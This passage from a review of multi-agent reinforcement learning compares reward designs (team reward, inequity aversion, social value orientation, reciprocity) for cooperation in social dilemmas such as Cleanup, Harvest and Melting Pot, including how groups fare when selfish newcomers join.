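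If both agents have equal weight, ρ = 1 gives the average return, which ranks the arrangements in the table as a team reward would. By the paper's formula, agents are therefore indifferent to inequality at ρ = 1, not at ρ = 0 as the paper says. As ρ approaches 0, the utility approaches the geometric mean, which ranks the arrangements by proportional fairness. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the utility approaches the lower of the two returns. It is then higher for the second arrangement, where the poorer agent has 3, than for the equal one, where both have 2, so even the most extreme setting doesn't make an agent destroy apples for the sake of equality.

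Too much altruism can make agents disagree. The experiments used α = 0.3, so each agent valued its partner's return more than its own. With ρ = 0.6, agent A's utility rises from 2.9 in the first arrangement to 4.1 in the second, but B's falls from 6.5 to 5.7. B would rather do all the cleaning while A eats, but A would rather help clean.

The main experiment used a two-agent version of Cleanup in which attempts to clean failed half the time. Each method had ten runs. In the table, an equality score of 0 means that one agent earned everything.

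| Training reward | Collective return | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined utility | 310 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Team average | 180 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Individual reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 |

The pairs trained on the team average cleaned almost as often as those with the combined utility, but one agent in each pair did all the cleaning. Perhaps the single harvester couldn't collect all the apples that grew.

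More altruism (a smaller α) led agents to clean more and share the work better, until α became very small and equality dropped sharply. A stronger concern about inequality hardly changed total cleaning, but agents divided the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest with two agents, the combined utility also gave the highest return, at 720 compared with 580 for the team average, but this comparison used only one random seed. Incomes in Harvest were fairly equal under every method, so a preference for fairness had little inequality to reduce.

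The paper appeared online in 2026 but carries the heading of a 2022 conference. All its agents learned with A2C, which is closely related to the A3C algorithm that Hughes and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether the advantage over a team reward would hold with PPO.

### Social value orientation

All these designs can give every agent the same preference. People differ, and psychologists describe one of the differences as social value orientation, how much a person wants for themselves relative to others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

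θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

At 0° an agent receives all the reward, at 45° it receives as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it receives nothing while they receive something. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

individual reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, and the angle is calculated from running reward scores like those in inequity aversion. In the orchards, A's angle is 11° and B's is 79°. Both are 34° away from a target of 45°, so this version has the same problem with unequal abilities. Demir and colleagues tested the other penalty in Harvest, where low earners seemed to aim at high earners.

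The angle doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards, so two agents that earn 1 each meet a 45° target as well as two that earn 10 each. Some later researchers instead use the angle to set weights, so that the training reward is cos θ times an agent's own reward plus sin θ times the others' average. The two versions can favour different outcomes. At 45°, an agent's weighted sum is higher when it earns 10 and its partner earns 2 than when both earn 5, because the total is higher, while the angle penalty alone favours 5 each.

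### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play each episode, so an agent couldn't rely on always having the same partners. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In uniform populations every agent had the same target angle. In mixed populations the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives mean collective returns and, where the group earned a substantial amount, equality scores:

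| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform populations of complete altruists had high returns, but a few agents received most of the reward. Some agents had to eat the apples even though every agent wanted the others to have them, so a minority specialised in eating while most supported the group. The mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided this split, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the complete altruists.

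That result doesn't show that the mixture was responsible, because McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°. An angle slightly below 90° might work well even if every agent has it, since each would then aim to get some apples for itself. The only direct comparison is at 45°. Mixed populations did slightly better than uniform ones in HarvestPatch, though results varied a lot between runs, and neither mixed nor uniform populations earned much in Cleanup.

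Across all populations, McKee and colleagues also found significantly higher median returns in the mixed ones than in the uniform ones. But the uniform populations had only three target angles, one of which produced the extreme specialisation. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but had no such significant effect in Cleanup.

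The agents' behaviour followed their targets in one successful mixed population from each game. Agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other harvesters. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and went to the river while they could still see apples in the orchard.

In a follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested whether different angles produce different behaviour in more kinds of games. They used the weighted-sum version in two-player games modelled on Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the five-player Externality Mushrooms. Selfish agents trained together behaved much alike, while agents with angles from −15° to 75° differed clearly in how often they cooperated. In Externality Mushrooms, which also had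 an agent at 90°, agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that reward others, while those with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and even the orange ones that destroy red mushrooms.

These experiments, with three random seeds per game, support the finding that varied preferences lead to varied behaviour, but Madhushani and colleagues didn't compare the collective returns of mixed and uniform populations. They used the varied agents to train selfish agents to play with unfamiliar partners, which helped in only some games.

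Almost all the learning experiments on these designs used small grid games. Inferred rewards are the only design that the papers also tested outside a grid, in Escape Room, which has no map to explore. There, Mohamed and colleagues found that at least one self-referenced method reached the best possible total in groups of two to twelve agents. The experiments on unequal roles, proportional fairness, the combined utility and mixed populations all used grids, even when the underlying game came from a simple payoff table.

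## What happens when selfish newcomers join

Designers can change the training reward only for agents they train themselves. A newcomer trained elsewhere may have learned from its individual reward alone. It can exploit group members whose policies are fixed. If the members are still learning, it can change what they learn. It may also earn so much that owners replace their cooperative agents with copies of it.

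### Free-riders in the contribution game

Suppose selfish newcomers take some of the five places in the contribution game and keep their units, while the remaining members go on giving.

| Newcomers | Each member earns | Each newcomer earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | | 15 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7 |

Selfish newcomers can free-ride on members whose policies are fixed, whatever reward those members trained on. A member with a fixed policy responds to a free-rider only if it learned to during training, and it had no chance to learn if its partners always gave.

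If the members are still learning, the result depends on their training reward. With a team reward averaged over all five players, giving still adds 0.4 to each member's training reward. A designer who doesn't know what the newcomer earns may average over the four members instead. Giving then takes 1 from the giver and returns 0.6 to each of the four members, including the giver, for a net gain of 1.4, or 0.35 each. Giving raises the members' training reward as long as at least two members remain. It also raises the giver's training reward when members share only part of their rewards with one another, provided each keeps less than 0.6 of its own. In all these cases the members keep giving, and the newcomer keeps earning more than they do.

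Inequity-averse members may stop giving when selfish newcomers join, because guilt makes giving worthwhile only if enough others give. With a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy, a member who gives loses 0.4 but avoids a guilt penalty of 0.45 when one newcomer keeps its unit, so the members continue to give. With two newcomers, the avoided penalty falls to 0.3, and the members stop. If the envy weight is also 0.6, one newcomer is enough to make them stop, because giving then adds an envy penalty of 0.15. The members then learn to keep their units, and all five players earn 1.

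A selfish newcomer exploits the team-reward group, but the members still earn 2.4. In the inequity-averse group, the newcomer can cause cooperation to collapse, which leaves the members with only 1. The newcomer then earns 1 as well, so it loses its advantage over them and gets less than the 3 it could have had by giving.

Removing the newcomer afterwards doesn't restore cooperation. Once every agent keeps instead of giving, an agent that starts giving has no guilt penalty to escape, so nothing offsets its loss, and envy may add to it. The members would all have to start giving again at the same time.

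### Why guilt leaves agents exposed

Guilt gives an agent no reason to resist a newcomer that earns more reward than the agent does. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, guilt helped only when enough agents had it.

Suppose Cleanup needs two of five agents at the river at all times, and each of the three places in the orchard yields 100 apples per episode. If five guilty agents take turns, each gets 60. If a newcomer that never cleans replaces one of them, it gets 100, and the other four share the remaining 200, so each gets 50 and spends half its time cleaning instead of two fifths. With two such newcomers, each of the three remaining guilty agents gets about 33. The group still harvests 300 apples, so the problem can't be seen in the collective return.

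Guilt also weakens as newcomers arrive. The formula for inequity aversion divides the penalty by the number of other agents, so each newcomer that stays ahead in reward removes a quarter of the largest guilt penalty a member could receive. At some point the members have too little reason to clean, and the harvest falls too.

### Melting Pot

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested how groups cope with strangers on a larger scale. Their test suite, Melting Pot, contained 21 games for two to sixteen players. They trained groups with three algorithms: A3C, V-MPO (a newer general-purpose method) and OPRE (a method designed for several agents). They trained one version of each algorithm on individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, another on a team reward. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

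The experimenters then placed the agents in about 85 scenarios with bots they had never met. In some scenarios a few bots joined a larger group of agents, and in others a few agents joined a group of bots. The experimenters had trained the bots to behave in particular ways, for example by rewarding them for eating apples but not for cleaning. None of the agents or bots learned during the tests, so Melting Pot measures how fixed policies perform among strangers.

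The score was the agents' own average return, excluding the bots'. Agents trained on team rewards scored worse overall than agents trained on individual rewards. The table gives some results for V-MPO. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt here are eight-player grid games in which agents collect items that represent their choices and then confront one another in pairs.

| Game and company | Trained on individual rewards | Trained on a team reward |
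|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, own group | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 6 agents with 2 defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Cleanup, own group | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Cleanup, 4 agents with 3 free-riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Harvest, own group | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Harvest, 14 agents with 2 overharvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Harvest, 10 agents with 6 overharvesters | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Stag Hunt, own group | 26.8 | 25.4 |
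| Stag Hunt, 1 agent among 7 hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Stag Hunt, 1 agent among 7 stag hunters | 29.8 | 18.1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors among eight players eliminated the advantage of the team reward. In Harvest, two overharvesters removed most of it and six removed all of it. This fits the earlier finding that even a single defector can do severe damage in Harvest.

Team-reward agents kept an advantage in Cleanup, even with three free-riders among seven players. Leibo and colleagues report that only agents trained on a team reward learned to play this game significantly better than random. Selfish A3C agents trained directly in the scenario with three free-riders, for up to a billion steps, still earned 0. A cooperative group can therefore do better than a selfish one even when free-riders exploit it.

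Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The large drops are more reliable, because groups trained with the other two algorithms show the same pattern in all three of these social dilemmas.

### Exploited, or just unprepared

Leibo and colleagues single out two games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which is better. In both games, team-reward agents trained with A3C or OPRE did about as well as other agents or better in their own groups, but much worse with strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that the team-reward agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them.

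Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because team-reward agents also did badly with strangers who were willing to cooperate. Among seven stag hunters, a lone team-reward agent trained with V-MPO earned 18.1, compared with 29.8 for an agent trained on individual rewards. In Bach or Stravinsky, a lone A3C agent visiting a group that always chose Bach only had to choose Bach too. The team-reward agent failed to follow this convention and earned 1.9, while the agent trained on individual rewards earned 8.3. Under a team reward for eight players, an agent's own reward makes up only an eighth of what it learns from, so it may never have become good at earning reward for itself.

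In Cleanup, some of the drop may have come from losing specialists. Leibo and colleagues drew each tested agent at random from the trained group, so the same agent could fill several places. They note that groups usually do best in Cleanup with two cleaners. If two of the seven trained agents did all the cleaning, four random draws would include at least two cleaners only 32% of the time, and no cleaner 26% of the time.

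Another test suggests that the agents had specialised in this way. When the experimenters filled every place with copies of one agent, the return of the V-MPO team-reward agents fell from 188.6 to 13.5, even without newcomers. Copies of a full-time cleaner grow apples that none of them eats, while copies of a full-time harvester get no apples. So the drop from 188.6 to 28.4 with free-riders shows how fragile the group was, but doesn't measure how much reward the free-riders took.

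In scenarios where the trained agents didn't outnumber the bots, Leibo and colleagues found that the bots usually earned more with team-reward agents than with agents trained on individual rewards. The exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where team-reward agents had learned too little to be useful partners, perhaps because of laziness. In most games, the extra earnings didn't make the bots' incomes less equal. An owner who wants high earnings and a designer who cares about everyone the agents meet could therefore rank the same agents differently.

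### Later versions and the contest

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. They also let players have different roles and trained each algorithm three times per game instead of once. In some two-player games, they trained five agents together so each met several partners. They argue that without such tests, researchers may mistake agents that have only adapted to one another for agents that have learned to cooperate.

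A high score in Melting Pot doesn't prove cooperative ability either. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao et al., 2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams entered agents for testing in 51 unfamiliar scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and fitted a statistical model to each entry's results. The model estimates the probability that an entry has each ability, and a base rate of success when an ability isn't needed. It predicts the score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each label.

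The base rate can easily outweigh social ability in this model. In a scenario that requires two of the seven abilities, an entry with a base rate of 0.95 and a probability of 0.7 for each required ability has a predicted score of 0.95⁵ × 0.7², or 0.38. A more socially able entry, with 0.9 for each required ability but a base rate of 0.85, gets 0.36. When no ability is required, the scores are 0.70 and 0.32.

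The contest's top entries had higher base rates, meaning they did best in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. The organisers say the winning entry used a policy written by hand for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that other leading teams also gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

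The evidence for the individual abilities is weaker. Some labels applied to few scenarios. The model also predicted some entries' results poorly, so Tešić and colleagues left those entries out of the ability profiles. They discarded every label that was associated with higher scores, because they assumed a demand should make a scenario harder. This could exclude a real social ability that mattered mostly in easy games.

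### When the highest earners multiply

A group that can tolerate one free-rider may still not last if the agents that earn the most multiply, which might happen because owners copy them or people imitate them. Suppose a large population forms random groups of five for the contribution game, and a fraction p of the population always gives. A giver earns 0.6 + 2.4p on average and a keeper earns 1 + 2.4p. Keepers earn 0.4 more whatever the value of p, so they spread until nobody gives and average earnings have fallen from 3 to 1. This kind of selection therefore eliminates agents that always give, such as team-reward agents.

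Inequity-averse agents can survive if they stop giving soon enough, even though stopping harms the group they are in. Say they have guilt and envy weights of 0.6, and each group plays 50 rounds. They give for the first five rounds, then stop for good if anyone has kept. In those five rounds, selfish agents gain an average advantage of 5 × 0.4 = 2. In the remaining 45 rounds, everyone in a mixed group earns 1, but a group of five inequity-averse agents earns 3 each. If inequity-averse agents make up a share p of the population, each one lands in such a group with probability p⁴, which is worth an average of 45 × 2 × p⁴ = 90p⁴. This exceeds 2 if p is above about 0.39, so inequity-averse agents spread if they start above that share and die out if they start below it.

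*Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) reports a more favourable result in a bargaining game. Two players each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units from a stock of 10. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players subtract a quarter of the difference between the two shares from their own share, whichever player is ahead, so their guilt and envy are equally strong.

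In the model, each player has one partner for 50 rounds. It keeps count of the partner's past demands and chooses the best reply to them, starting from random beliefs. Simulations gave the following average totals, where splitting the stock equally in every round would yield 250:

| Player | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

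Fair-minded players earn more than selfish ones with either kind of partner. If types that earn more always grow faster, fair-minded players will take over a very large population from any starting share above zero. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players. Fair-minded players took over in 990 of them, and selfish players won only in populations that started with very few fair-minded players.

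One reason is that fair-minded players are harder to push into accepting a small share. Suppose a player expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player settles for 2.5 once it thinks the chance of a 7.5 demand is above 50%. A fair-minded player dislikes being behind, so it settles only when it thinks that chance is above 71%. When the two types met, the fair-minded player got the larger share in 7.2% of runs and the selfish player in 2.1%. Two fair-minded players also lost less to incompatible demands. They reached a stable pair of demands after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players.

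Torsell's use of learning matters to the result. Models of this kind usually assume that players always reach an equilibrium. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises this assumption for artificially restricting the strategies players might use. With Torsell's weights, every pairing of types has the same three equilibria, and the fair-minded players' advantage comes from how quickly and how often learners reach each one.

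The result doesn't carry over to the contribution game. A selfish player whose partner demands half does best by also demanding half, so fair-minded players are not easy to exploit, but in the contribution game a selfish player with generous partners does best by keeping its unit. Torsell also warns that the model includes only two types and one game, and that inequity aversion may be a disadvantage in other games. The advantage over selfish partners came mainly from refusing small shares, which envy causes, so the result is little evidence that guilt alone would help agents.

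### Cooperating only with cooperators

One way to respond to exploitation is to make cooperation conditional. In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich extended tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, to games with many steps. As *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, an agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting one, then switches between them according to the partner's behaviour. The agent has to learn policies for both players before the game and be able to recognise defection.

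Selfish agents can be hard to recognize in Cleanup because a cleaner may not see the orchard. An absent partner might be resting, harvesting its fair share, or never going to return.

Groups of more than two players also face the problem of whom to punish. Suppose members of the contribution game give only if all the others gave in the previous round. Over ten rounds, a newcomer that always gives earns 30, while one that always keeps earns 12.4 (3.4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). A newcomer that is still learning therefore has a strong reason to give. But if its policy is fixed on keeping, the members punish one another along with it, and everyone earns 1 per round from then on. If the members instead tolerate one player that keeps, they avoid this collapse, but the newcomer earns 3.4 in every round and has no reason to change.

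Melting Pot included conditional cooperators as bots. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a lone trained agent joined seven of them. Each bot cooperated until partners had defected on it twice, then defected against everyone, so the newcomer could defect up to 14 times before the last bot turned against it. Agents trained on individual rewards earned between 33 and 52 in this scenario, more than the 19 to 23 that team-reward agents earned by cooperating in their own groups. When the bots tolerated no defections, the individually rewarded agents earned roughly a third less but still more than agents in the cooperative groups, so the threat of punishment didn't make defection unprofitable.

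Conditional cooperators were better newcomers for a group that was already cooperative. In Cleanup, one of these bots cleaned only while at least one other agent was cleaning. When it joined six V-MPO agents trained on a team reward, those agents earned an average of 250.5 each, compared with 188.6 in their own group.

Agents that can choose their partners can respond to a defector alone. Morri and colleagues cite work by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues (2020), whose agents saw other players' recent actions and could learn to avoid defectors. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, colours identified the players, so six cooperative agents could have avoided the two defectors and played with one another. The trained agents didn't learn this, presumably because they had never met agents worth avoiding. In Cleanup, avoidance wouldn't help, since anyone in the orchard can eat apples that others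 made grow. Agents there can single out a free-rider only by fining it with the beam, and fines can ruin a group, as they did in Harvest.

### Training with randomised preferences

In 2020, Bowen Baker proposed training agents with randomly varying preferences. In some episodes an agent's training reward includes much of a particular partner's reward, and in others little or none. Agents are also uncertain about one another's preferences, so they have to judge from behaviour who is likely to cooperate.

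A simple version in the contribution game shows why this might teach caution. Suppose that in each episode, every player keeps a random fraction of its reward between 0.2 and 1 and shares the rest equally. Players that keep less than 0.6 gain by giving, so about half of all players give. A player that sees another give can infer that the other player probably shares more of its reward. Unlike an agent trained in a uniformly cooperative group, an agent trained in many such groups regularly meets free-riders and can learn how to respond to them.

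The agent has to see enough of its partners' behaviour to tell them apart, and it needs a response that affects one partner more than the rest, which the contribution game doesn't offer. Random preferences also cover only the kinds of behaviour they produce. An agent that has trained only with steady cleaners and steady eaters might mistake a bot that cleans for 250 steps and then eats for 250, like some in Melting Pot, for a free-rider. The varied training partners that Madhushani and colleagues used also helped in only some games.

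### Reciprocity from an agent's own reward

In 2026, Morri and colleagues published a method that lets an agent reciprocate without seeing its partner's rewards. The agent sees the full state of the game, both players' actions and its own reward. It learns to predict how the partner will respond to each action it might take. It also estimates the partner's return by applying the values it has learned for itself to the partner's position.

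The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own estimated return plus a multiple of the partner's:

cooperative value = own value + α × own value with the positions swapped

Here α sets how much the partner's position counts. The defecting policy subtracts the second term instead of adding it, so the agent learns to harm its partner, which is a harsher punishment than going back to selfish play.

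The agent decides when to switch by comparing what it gets from the partner's action with what it would expect from a cooperative partner. It adds up the shortfalls, and when the sum passes a threshold, it defects for a fixed number of steps. It then resets the sum to zero and cooperates again.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Counting only immediate rewards, each defection against a cooperator causes a shortfall of 3. If the threshold is 6, the third defection triggers a punishment of K rounds. A partner that always defects earns 4 a round for three rounds and 1 a round for the next K, an average of (12 + K)/(3 + K). If K is at least 2, this is below the 3 a round it would get by cooperating. The punishment can therefore be short, but the partner has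 to keep learning long enough to notice the effect.

Without the switch, the agent always cooperates and is easy to exploit. It earned 0.7 per round against a selfish PPO learner, which earned 3.7. With the switch, the pair's total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, whereas two PPO agents together earned 2. The result was the same whether the reciprocating agent had trained beforehand or learned its policies during the game. These experiments are good evidence that a newcomer can learn to cooperate when it is still adapting and has a single partner that can direct every punishment at it.

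The method requires both players to have the same actions and play the same kind of game, though their rewards can differ in size. An agent that only cleaned the river would misjudge a partner that could only harvest, because the values it computed as if it were in the partner's position would be wrong. Morri and colleagues tested only pairs and left larger groups to future work.

Switching didn't give the best result in their small two-player version of Cleanup either. The combined return was 14 for two PPO agents, 18 for a PPO agent paired with the permanently cooperative agent, and 16 for one paired with the switching agent. With five runs each, these differences are within the reported variation. The switching agent got its PPO partner to clean somewhat more, but it also tried to hit the partner with its beam about twice as often as the permanently cooperative agent did. A successful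 hit takes the partner out of play for five rounds, during which it can't clean the river.
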